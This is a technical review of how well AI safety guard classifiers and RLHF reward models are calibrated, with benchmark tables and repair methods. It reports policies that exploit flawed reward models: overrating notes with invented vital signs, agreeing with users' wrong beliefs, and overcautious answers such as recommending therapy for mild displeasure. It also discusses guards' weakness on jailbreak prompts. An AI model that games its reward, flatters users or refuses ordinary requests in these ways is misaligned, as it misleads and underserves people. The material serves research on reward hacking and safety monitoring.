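WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts and MD-Judge the lowest for answers, but both averages were above 10%. The ranges are more worrying than the averages, because an operator who knows a guard's ECE on one benchmark can't predict it on another. Differences in policy probably explain some of the variation. The HarmBench classifiers, for example, are meant to decide whether an attack has succeeded, and the Llama version had its worst ECE, 52.5%, on the answers in WildGuardMix, a general data set where 83% of the answers are safe.

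On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident, although in their appendix they list the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge as exceptions.

A classifier can also be more overconfident in one verdict than in the other. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful WildGuardMix prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. On this mix of prompts, its "unsafe" verdicts were right 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only 67%. A confidence of 95% would be nearly correct for an "unsafe" verdict but far too high for a "safe" one.

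### Benchmarks with only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain no harmless prompts, so ECE on them is a poor measure of calibration. For example, if a perfectly calibrated guard gives 100 prompts a score of 0.8, 80 of them are harmful. If a benchmark keeps only those 80, every prompt with a score of 0.8 is harmful, and the guard appears underconfident with an ECE of 0.20. A guard that gave every text a score of 1, harmful or not, would have an ECE of 0 on the same benchmark.

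In the audit, Llama Guard 2 missed 11.3% of the HarmBench prompts, but its ECE on them was 30.3%. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, so it accounts for at most 11.3 of the 30.3 points. At least 19 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

Which guard has the lowest average ECE for prompts also depends on these two benchmarks. Without them, WildGuard's average rises from 14.4% to 18.1%, while that of Aegis Permissive falls from 22.0% to 15.5%, the lowest of the six. The other four are between 19% and 21%.

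### Attack prompts and unfamiliar answers

Calibration was much worse on prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The six guards that judge prompts had an average ECE of about 51% on these, compared with 21% on the ordinary benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 54.0%, which matches the average for the five guards other than WildGuard. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because the three Llama Guard models had a lower ECE on the longest attack prompts than on the shortest.

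WildGuard's F1 score on the attack prompts was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Whatever the mix of prompts, an F1 of 92.8% means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which means WildGuard was often right about these prompts without being sure. If nearly all of the prompts are harmful, as their origin suggests, the selection effect described above also inflates the ECE.

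The guards were better calibrated on the answers to these attacks, with an average ECE of 20.3%, but ECE varied with the language model that wrote the answer. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. On answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2, most guards had an ECE of zero because the attacks failed and the answers were all clear refusals.

The groups of answers from the ten open models contain only 33 to 69 answers each, so chance contributes to the differences between them. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would show. It redraws every label at random, with the model's stated confidence as the probability of being right, and averages the ECE over 200 draws. For 60 answers, this baseline would be about 2% if all the confidences were near 0.97 and about 12% if they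 were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The gap between Qwen and Koala is probably too large to be chance, but a gap of five points between two groups would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a guard handles unfamiliar answers better if its training data came from many language models. Llama Guard was trained on answers from Meta's own models and Aegis on answers from Mistral's, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on answers from a wider range of models. This explanation is plausible, but the HarmBench developers had used this same set of attacks to validate their two classifiers, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the variety of their training data.

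Guards misclassify some answers because they are classifying the prompt instead. Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a blank, which is harmless after any prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a similar test from 2026 that paired the same safe answer with a safe prompt and an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers.

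### Three repairs without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections that don't change the guard's weights. The table shows how much each one changed the average ECE in percentage points, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Guard | Prompts: temperature | Prompts: contextual | Prompts: batch | Answers: temperature | Answers: contextual | Answers: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
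| Llama Guard | −2.2 | −2.7 | +0.6 | −3.3 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | −0.7 | −2.9 | +1.2 | −2.7 | +7.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +5.2 | −2.0 | +6.6 | −0.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | +0.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 | −1.9 | −7.1 | −2.8 |
| Aegis Permissive | −0.3 | −0.2 | +6.7 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| WildGuard | −0.4 | +9.7 | +6.9 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | −1.8 | +10.4 | −0.4 |
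| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | −3.2 | +8.7 | +1.2 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | +3.1 | +21.9 | +3.2 |

Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling by fitting each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and using it on every benchmark, since most of them have no validation set. On answers, this slightly improved calibration for eight of the nine guards but worsened it for MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before scaling. The small gains on prompts are overstated because the averages include XSTest. On the other six prompt benchmarks, the average ECE fell for three guards and rose for three, in each case by less than a point.

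Temperature scaling works better when the temperature is fitted on data similar to the test data. Fitting it on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training data reduced Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% when it was fitted on XSTest. Much of the remaining error is probably due to the asymmetry described above. Llama Guard's confidence needed to be much lower for "safe" verdicts but hardly needed to change for "unsafe" ones, and a single temperature moves both towards 50%.

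**Contextual calibration.** This method needs no labels. The operator gives the guard a blank in place of the text and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. Dividing each verdict's probability by its probability for the blank, and rescaling so that the two sum to 1, amounts to subtracting the blank's logit:

corrected logit = logit(text) − logit(blank).

WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is a logit of −5.3 for unsafe, so the correction adds 5.3 to every prompt's unsafe logit. This raises a 1% probability of being unsafe to 67%. On the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts, the correction cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1%. On the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are harmless, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

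Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of six guards. That finding also depends on the benchmarks with only harmful prompts, where any shift towards "unsafe" improves ECE. On the five mixed benchmarks, average ECE fell only for Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive.

The correction did work well on Aegis, though. Aegis Defensive is a stricter version of the same guard as Aegis Permissive, and it gave a blank input only a 29.4% probability of being safe. After the correction, Defensive's ECE was within 2.3 points of Permissive's uncorrected ECE on every prompt benchmark. The two versions seem to differ mostly by a constant shift, which this method can remove.

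Contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse on answers. Liu and colleagues think this is because a blank input is a poor substitute for a prompt and an answer that are each several sentences long.

Batch calibration averages a guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled texts (here, the whole test set) and subtracts the logarithm of that average for each verdict. This removes any overall preference for one verdict, which is sensible only if about half the texts are unsafe. On the SafeRLHF benchmark, which has exactly 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe answers, no guard's ECE got worse. On the WildGuardMix answers, of which 17% are unsafe, MD-Judge's ECE rose from 7.7% to 22.9%. For prompts, the method raised the average ECE of all six guards.

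None of the three methods was enough, because each makes only one kind of adjustment and uses no labels from the traffic it is meant to correct. Temperature scaling rescales the logits, and the other two methods only shift them. Platt scaling, which Liu and colleagues did not test, does both, and an operator could fit it with a few hundred labelled examples of its own traffic.

### Scoring the text under each label

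*Safety Reconstructed* traces both overconfidence and the shortcuts described earlier, such as relying on the phrase "credit card details", to the training objective. Most guards learn from only one target per example, the verdict token, however long the text is. Once a guard has learned a phrase that predicts the label, the loss does not push it to use the rest of the text.

The researchers' alternative, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label explains the text. They built it on LLaDA, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. To score a prompt, LLaDA-Guard first places the label "unsafe" next to it, hides 15% of the prompt's tokens and calculates how probable the hidden tokens are. It does the same with the label "safe". After averaging over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label, it takes the difference:

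s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe), and p(unsafe) = σ(s).

If the estimated log-probability of the text is −41 with the label "unsafe" and −43 with "safe", then s is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. To score an answer, the method hides only the answer's tokens and leaves the prompt visible, so the score depends on how probable the answer is under each label, given the prompt.

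The training loss combines the usual cross-entropy on the verdict, with s as the logit, and a term that rewards the model for reconstructing the text under its correct label. The second term makes every token contribute to the loss. But the cross-entropy can still fall simply because s becomes more extreme, as in any other classifier, so the design doesn't guarantee calibrated scores.

In tests on seven data sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard:

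| Data set | LLaDA-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.160 | 0.071 | 0.206 | 0.269 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.033 | 0.079 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| BeaverTails | 0.142 | 0.266 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| XSTest answers | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| PHTest (harmless only) | 0.151 | 0.075 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
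| Average | 0.0875 | 0.0951 | 0.1091 | 0.1384 |

LLaDA-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard is solid, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from BeaverTails alone. Without that data set, Llama Guard 3 averages 0.067 and LLaDA-Guard 0.079. Training on verdicts therefore doesn't always produce badly calibrated scores, since Llama Guard 3 is an ordinary verdict-token guard from 2024, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard trained only on labels. LLaDA-Guard has a clearer advantage in average cross-entropy loss, with 0.33 compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3 and 1.69 for the newer Llama Guard 4.

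The comparison doesn't isolate the training objective, because the guards also differ in base model and training data. LLaDA-Guard was trained on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and a newer Aegis data set, while other developers used larger and often proprietary collections. *Safety Reconstructed* does test the same LLaDA-Guard weights on predicting the verdict token directly. Average F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.79, but the paper gives no ECE for this version. The weights had also been trained on the new objective rather than on direct prediction.

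A fair test would fine-tune LLaDA twice on the same 40,000 examples, once with each objective, and compare the two guards before and after temperature scaling. It would also give both guards the same amount of computation. LLaDA-Guard scores each text six times, and its validation ECE improved when it averaged over several sets of hidden tokens instead of using one. Averaging might also help an ordinary guard, for example over several wordings of its instruction.

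The two audits also report different ECEs for the same guards. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat was 19.8% in Liu and colleagues' audit and 8.0% in *Safety Reconstructed*. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, the figures were 13.9% and 7.7%. Different instructions or a different way of reading the verdict token could explain these gaps, but the cause isn't clear. The gaps are larger than most of the differences between guards.

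### Calibration and the ranking of mistakes

An operator who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers needs the guard's mistakes to be among its least confident verdicts. ECE doesn't measure this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026, Illinois Institute of Technology) measured it separately for six general-purpose language models and four guards on the same items. Hu took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety benchmarks and asked the general-purpose models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it.

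The models made very different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, despite missing the most harm. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. If people reviewed the half of the items on which it was least confident, its error rate on the other half would be 24.7%, compared with 32.2% on all items. Gemma 2 9B had a higher ECE of 16.8%, but the same procedure would cut its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%.

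Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. In all six models, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probability of the answer token but was worse at ranking mistakes. With OLMo, the ECE was 4.0% for the stated confidence and 12.7% for the token probability.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures of 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by these temperatures reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a far better result than Liu and colleagues got. The main reason is probably that Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of benchmarks and the same share of harmful items. An operator should expect similar results only if the labelled examples come from its own traffic. Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts, so Llama 3.1 still flagged 85% of the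 harmless items.

Hu left one benchmark on everyday morality out of the comparison with guards, since content-safety policies don't cover that topic. The last column is the error rate among the model's most confident verdicts, averaged over every possible share of items it could be left to decide. A lower number means that confidence better separates wrong verdicts from correct ones.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Ranking of mistakes |
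|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guards were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model, but ShieldGemma was worse at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct verdicts. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses are probably confident verdicts that are correct under that policy. WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

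### Why audits can't identify the cause

Many commercial guards return a verdict without a score, so outsiders can't measure their calibration, but they can still estimate which verdicts are wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) treated three open guards as closed and used other models to predict, from the text and the verdict, whether the verdict was correct. On held-out data sets, the predicted probabilities could still rank the mistakes usefully even where their calibration had got worse. On Hu's measure of ranking, where lower is better, the three guards scored between 0.33 and 0.44 without any ranking and between 0.17 and 0.22 with the best predictors.

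Anyone can measure an open guard's scores, but developers seldom publish full training details, such as the number of epochs, which checkpoint they kept or how many people labelled each example. MD-Judge's low ECE could come from early stopping, careful labels or training data that happened to resemble the benchmarks. Some developers also train against overconfidence directly. The loss in *UniGuard*, for example, penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

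This missing information can matter a lot. The ECE of the medical classifier described earlier tripled between two checkpoints of the same run, while its accuracy stayed the same. Two guards with different base models could differ by that much simply because one developer stopped training later.

An auditor can narrow down the causes by fitting a scale and a shift to the guard's scores, using labelled examples from the same source as the test set. If most of the excess loss disappears, the guard separates safe from unsafe text well but its scores are on the wrong scale, as the theory predicts for long training. A mismatch in policy or in the share of harmful texts can produce the same result, and the auditor needs checkpoints from the training run to tell these causes apart.

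## Miscalibrated scores as rewards

Whether a miscalibrated reward model harms the policy depends on how the developer uses its scores. Some methods use only the order of the scores, so an error that temperature scaling could fix doesn't affect them. Others use the size of the differences between scores, so an overconfident reward model pushes the policy further than people's preferences justify.

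### Which errors reach the policy

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Neither temperature scaling nor adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt changes which answer is kept. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this method, however wrong its probabilities are.

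Reinforcement learning uses more than the order. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the language model as it was before this training. The policy is trained to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy).

The KL divergence takes the policy's own answers and averages the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, restate a known result about the policy that maximises this quantity. Its probability for each answer is proportional to

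base probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's score. Since r appears only in r/β, doubling all scores has the same effect as halving β. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A calibrated reward model gives A a margin of 1.39, and at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1.39) = 4. If an overconfident reward model doubles the margin, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by 16. A developer who tries several values of β and has people judge the resulting policies will correct for this without noticing. But margins tend to grow as the reward model trains, so a developer who switches to a later checkpoint and keeps the old β effectively weakens the KL penalty.

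The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but real training may stop well short of it. Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001, at which a score difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. They thought the penalty had very little effect for most of the run. With a penalty this weak, how far the policy moves depends mostly on how long training lasts.

A third group of methods removes the scale of the scores. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 then have the same effect as scores of 10, 20 and 30, so overconfidence that multiplies every score by the same factor does no harm. But scores of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 also have the same effect. If the model is calibrated,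 such close scores mean that people would have almost no preference among the answers, and dividing by the standard deviation discards that information.

### Adding scores and comparing prompts

When a developer adds the scores of two reward models, their scale matters under every method. Suppose answer A should score 2 points higher than answer B on helpfulness and 3 points lower on safety, so that B's total is 1 point higher. If the helpfulness model doubles its margin to 4 points, A's total is 1 point higher instead, and even best-of-n sampling picks the wrong answer.

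Wang and colleagues derive the best weights for a simpler case, in which several models judge which of two answers is correct. If the models' margins in favour of the correct answer are independent and normally distributed, each model's weight should be proportional to its average margin μ divided by the variance s². Temperature scaling produces these weights, because the right temperature for normally distributed margins is s²/(2μ), and dividing the scores by it multiplies them by 2μ/s². A developer can therefore scale each model's scores separately and then add them.

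Suppose two models each pick the correct answer 84% of the time, but one has an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while both figures are 3 for the other. Adding their raw scores gives an accuracy of 90%, and adding their scaled scores gives 92%. Shared mistakes matter more than scale here. By the paper's formula, five models with an accuracy of 84% would together reach 99% if their margins were independent, but only 90% if the correlation between the margins were 0.5.

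Comparing scores across prompts causes a different problem. The earlier reward model scores coding answers 5 points higher than poems, so if a developer builds a training set from the highest-scoring tenth of all answers, it will be mostly code. All prompts also share the policy's weights, so without normalisation, the prompts with the widest gaps between their answers' scores have the most influence on each update.

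### A rare answer with too high a score

Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are of a bad type, such as answers with invented facts. Their true value is −1 and that of all other answers is 0, but the reward model gives the bad type a score of 3 and everything else 0. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model of this kind. At β = 1, the optimal policy's share of bad answers is

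0.01 × e³ / (0.01 × e³ + 0.99) = 0.17.

| Method | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 17% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 80% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Best of 100 | 63% |

In best-of-n sampling, the share of selected answers that are bad equals the chance that at least one of the n answers is bad. This share would be the same if the reward model overrated the bad type by much less, as long as that type still scored highest.

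An ordinary calibration test would probably miss this error. About 2% of answer pairs drawn at random from the base policy contain exactly one bad answer. For those pairs, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the bad answer 95% of the time, but the true rate is 27%. If the model is calibrated on all other pairs, its ECE is 0.014, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise in a test with 1,000 pairs.

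The same reward model is much worse calibrated on answers from the policy it has trained. At β = 0.5, 32% of pairs contain exactly one bad answer, and the ECE is 0.22, because the policy now produces many more of the answers that the reward model gets wrong.

Temperature scaling is a poor remedy. A temperature of 2 would cut the share at β = 1 from 17% to 4%, but the bad type would still have the highest score. It would also halve every useful score difference between answers, and doubling β would have exactly the same effect. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that this kind of training can amplify errors in a misaligned reward.

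### Can quality fall if the order is right?

We can say fairly exactly when optimisation lowers true quality. For a given prompt, best-of-n sampling and the KL-optimal policy both multiply an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Answers with the same score get the same factor, so their average quality stays what it was under the base policy.

If that average quality rises with the score, moving probability towards higher scores raises overall quality, however overconfident the reward model is. Quality can fall only if answers with higher scores are worse on average somewhere in the range, as they are at a score of 3 in the example. If scores are too extreme but average quality still rises with them, the policy moves further from the base than the gain in quality justifies, and the gain looks larger than it is.

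For example, suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25, because its high score is partly due to noise. Halving every score would make the average score match the average quality, but the same answer would still be selected.

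This argument has two gaps. It applies to each prompt separately, so good calibration on average across prompts isn't enough. It also assumes that training treats answers with equal scores equally. One type of answer may be easier to learn than another, and the policy may drift towards long or repetitive answers that were rare at that score before training.

### Training on one reward model and scoring with another

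Bai and colleagues tested how far a policy could exploit its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one of them and scored the answers with both. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training. In the run they highlight, the scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used for training giving the higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

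A gap between the two reward models' scores doesn't by itself mean that the policy has got worse. In the example with noisy scores, a second reward model with its own independent noise would give the selected answers an average of 1.25 instead of 2.5, even though they really are better than average. The test can also miss problems because the two reward models may have the same flaw, which is why Bai and colleagues say it isn't conclusive. When crowdworkers compared the policies directly, the policies did improve during training, but not by the amount the reward model's scores predicted.

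Earlier in the project, the policies had also learned to answer any remotely sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores were at the very top of the range in the training data. In the harmlessness conversations used for training, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer of each pair, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer would look like.

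In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. The gold model labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models and could score the policy at any point. As the policy was optimised against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

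Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced these results with open models and also tried flipping 25% of the labels. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. Validation loss did not predict which models would cause overoptimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model with the highest loss did not cause it, while others with lower losses did.

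That makes sense given the argument above. Part of the validation loss is calibration error, which doesn't affect best-of-n sampling. The rest is an average over ordinary pairs of answers, whereas Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, so their result depended on how the model ranked a few extreme ones. But the evidence is weak. The five models had nearly the same loss, so a large difference might still matter. All five were also trained for five epochs, well past the usual one, and the study didn't measure their calibration.

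Coste and colleagues found that combining the five models worked better than relying on one. They tried the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling still led to overoptimisation when it used the average, but not when it used either of the other two. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation with a single reward model took a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt the final policy. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough.

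Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.2 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing every score by 20, so it shrinks correct differences between scores along with wrong ones. A disagreement penalty lowers only the scores that the five models disagree on, so it can change the order of the answers, which is probably why it had a smaller downside.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

A reward model that ranks responses more accurately doesn't always produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' training from 2 to 5,730 steps. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

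The study can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and reward models trained for different lengths of time probably had different score scales, which would change the effective strength of any fixed KL penalty. Other reward models judged the policies, and these were hardly more accurate than the best ones under test. For relevance, the judge was 69.6% accurate, while the tested reward models ranged from 49% to 69%. The best result among many noisy runs can also land in the middle of the range by chance.

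Razin and colleagues identify low reward variance as one cause of slow training. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the updates are tiny. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound on that time tenfold.

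In their experiments, an existing reward model served as the true reward. They made a version of it that kept every answer in the right order but separated the answers less. Then they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against this version, against the true reward, and against five ordinary reward models:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
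| Five ordinary reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True order, smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% |

The version with the smaller differences improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

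This is the clearest evidence that the size of the scores can do harm by itself, because the scores ranked the answers perfectly. But they only slowed progress and didn't make the final result worse. The harm may also depend on the algorithm, since the main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does divide by the spread of the scores, which should remove at least part of the disadvantage.

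High reward variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried, and its scores rose the most in training. The true reward did not rise to match, because the model often ranked answers wrongly. The best reward model also varied by policy.

### Replacing scores with ranks

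A developer can also discard the sizes of the scores and keep only their ranks. *InfAlign* defines an answer's "calibrated reward" as the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 others gets 0.90. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves this number the same, so overconfidence doesn't affect it. Differences in scores between prompts don't affect it either, because the ranks for every prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

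Ranks also give an exact link between the two main methods, best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty. If C is an answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-n sampling multiplies the answer's probability by n × C^(n−1). With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL-penalty formula gives the same policy when the reward is log C and β = 1/(n − 1).

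To estimate the ranks, the researchers drew 100 answers from the base policy for each training prompt. Their error bound gives a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. Training on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the comparison methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about the same trade-off on summaries. Win rates came from a larger reward model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time.

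Using ranks as rewards limits the effect of one very high score, but it can't correct a wrong order. In the example with the rare bad answers, the bad type has a rank of 0.995 and everything else ties at 0.495. At β = 1, replacing raw scores with ranks lowers the share of bad answers from 17% to 1.6%. But rewards between 0 and 1 need a much smaller β to have much effect, and the experiments used values from 0.01 to 0.09. Even at 0.09, the largest of these, 72% of the answers would be bad.

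### Choosing which answers to label

If the problem is rare answers, the obvious solution is to have people label more of them. Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of answers from their latest policies and retrained the reward model. In a controlled test, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another with the same number drawn evenly from three stages of development. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

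Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which answers a developer should label before the main training run, if there is money for only a few. They prove a limit on how much worse the final policy can be than one trained on the true reward, counting both quality and the KL penalty:

loss ≤ (1 / 2β) × coverage × variance of the remaining error.

The variance is computed over the labelled answers, so an error that is the same for every answer doesn't add to it. Coverage is the largest factor by which training could make an answer more common than it was in the labelled sample. If the labelled answers are sampled from the base policy, the bad type in the example goes from 1% of them to 80% of the trained policy's answers at β = 0.5, a factor of 80. If half the labelled answers were bad, the factor would be 1.6.

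Envelope sampling keeps this factor as small as possible. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that a policy resulting from any reward close to the current one would give that answer, then samples answers in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, the developer trains a policy on the uncorrected reward and draws answers from it, keeping the rarer ones more often.

Labelling the trained policy's answers without this adjustment can miss errors. Suppose there is a second type of bad answer, also at 1% but with a score of 2. At β = 0.25, the first type makes up 98% of the trained policy's answers and the second 2%. If the labels correct only the first type, the second will make up more than 97% of the answers in the next run.

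The researchers tested the method on notes of doctors' appointments. The reward came from a language model that scored how complete each note was, and it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 scored eight notes as a stand-in for physicians, and the researchers used those scores to rewrite the judge's instructions. They then trained the policy on the corrected judge:

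| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from base policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The base policy produces these bad notes at a rate of 1.6%, so a sample of eight notes has only a 12% chance of including at least one, and the first correction was based on few of them. The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150).

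In a second test, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after optimising for the uncorrected judge. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels from the base policy, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. This test overstates how many base-policy labels are needed, because each label corrected only one answer to one question. A reward model that learned the general pattern would need fewer.

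The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the current one, which a developer usually can't check. Recalibration here also does more than temperature scaling, because it adjusts the judge's scores for individual answers and therefore changes their order.

### Removing a bias from the scores

Many papers on "reward calibration" aim to remove a bias, which is the third sense of the phrase described at the start. These corrections also change the ranking, so they can affect best-of-n sampling.

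*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models overrate the answers of certain language models. It compared each language model's average reward score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The overrated models had all been through preference training, which may have taught them to exploit flaws that reward models share.

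The gap between two models' Arena ratings implies a win rate, so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons. CHARM adds a constant to the reward model's scores for an overrated model's answers, chosen so that the average predicted win rate against a reference model matches the one from the Arena. It then relabels pairs of answers from the two models and trains the reward model further on them. Across five reward models, the average score on RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points, and the largest gain was 1.6. Training on the same pairs without the constant changed little. The reward model that started with the least bias got slightly worse.

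CHARM could treat overconfidence as bias. Suppose one language model wins 64% of its comparisons with another, and a reward model ranks the answers well but has margins three times too large. If the margin is the same on every pair, the reward model predicts a win rate of 85%. CHARM would then subtract 1.15 points from every answer by the better model, although the right correction is to divide all scores by 3. Fitting a temperature first would avoid this.

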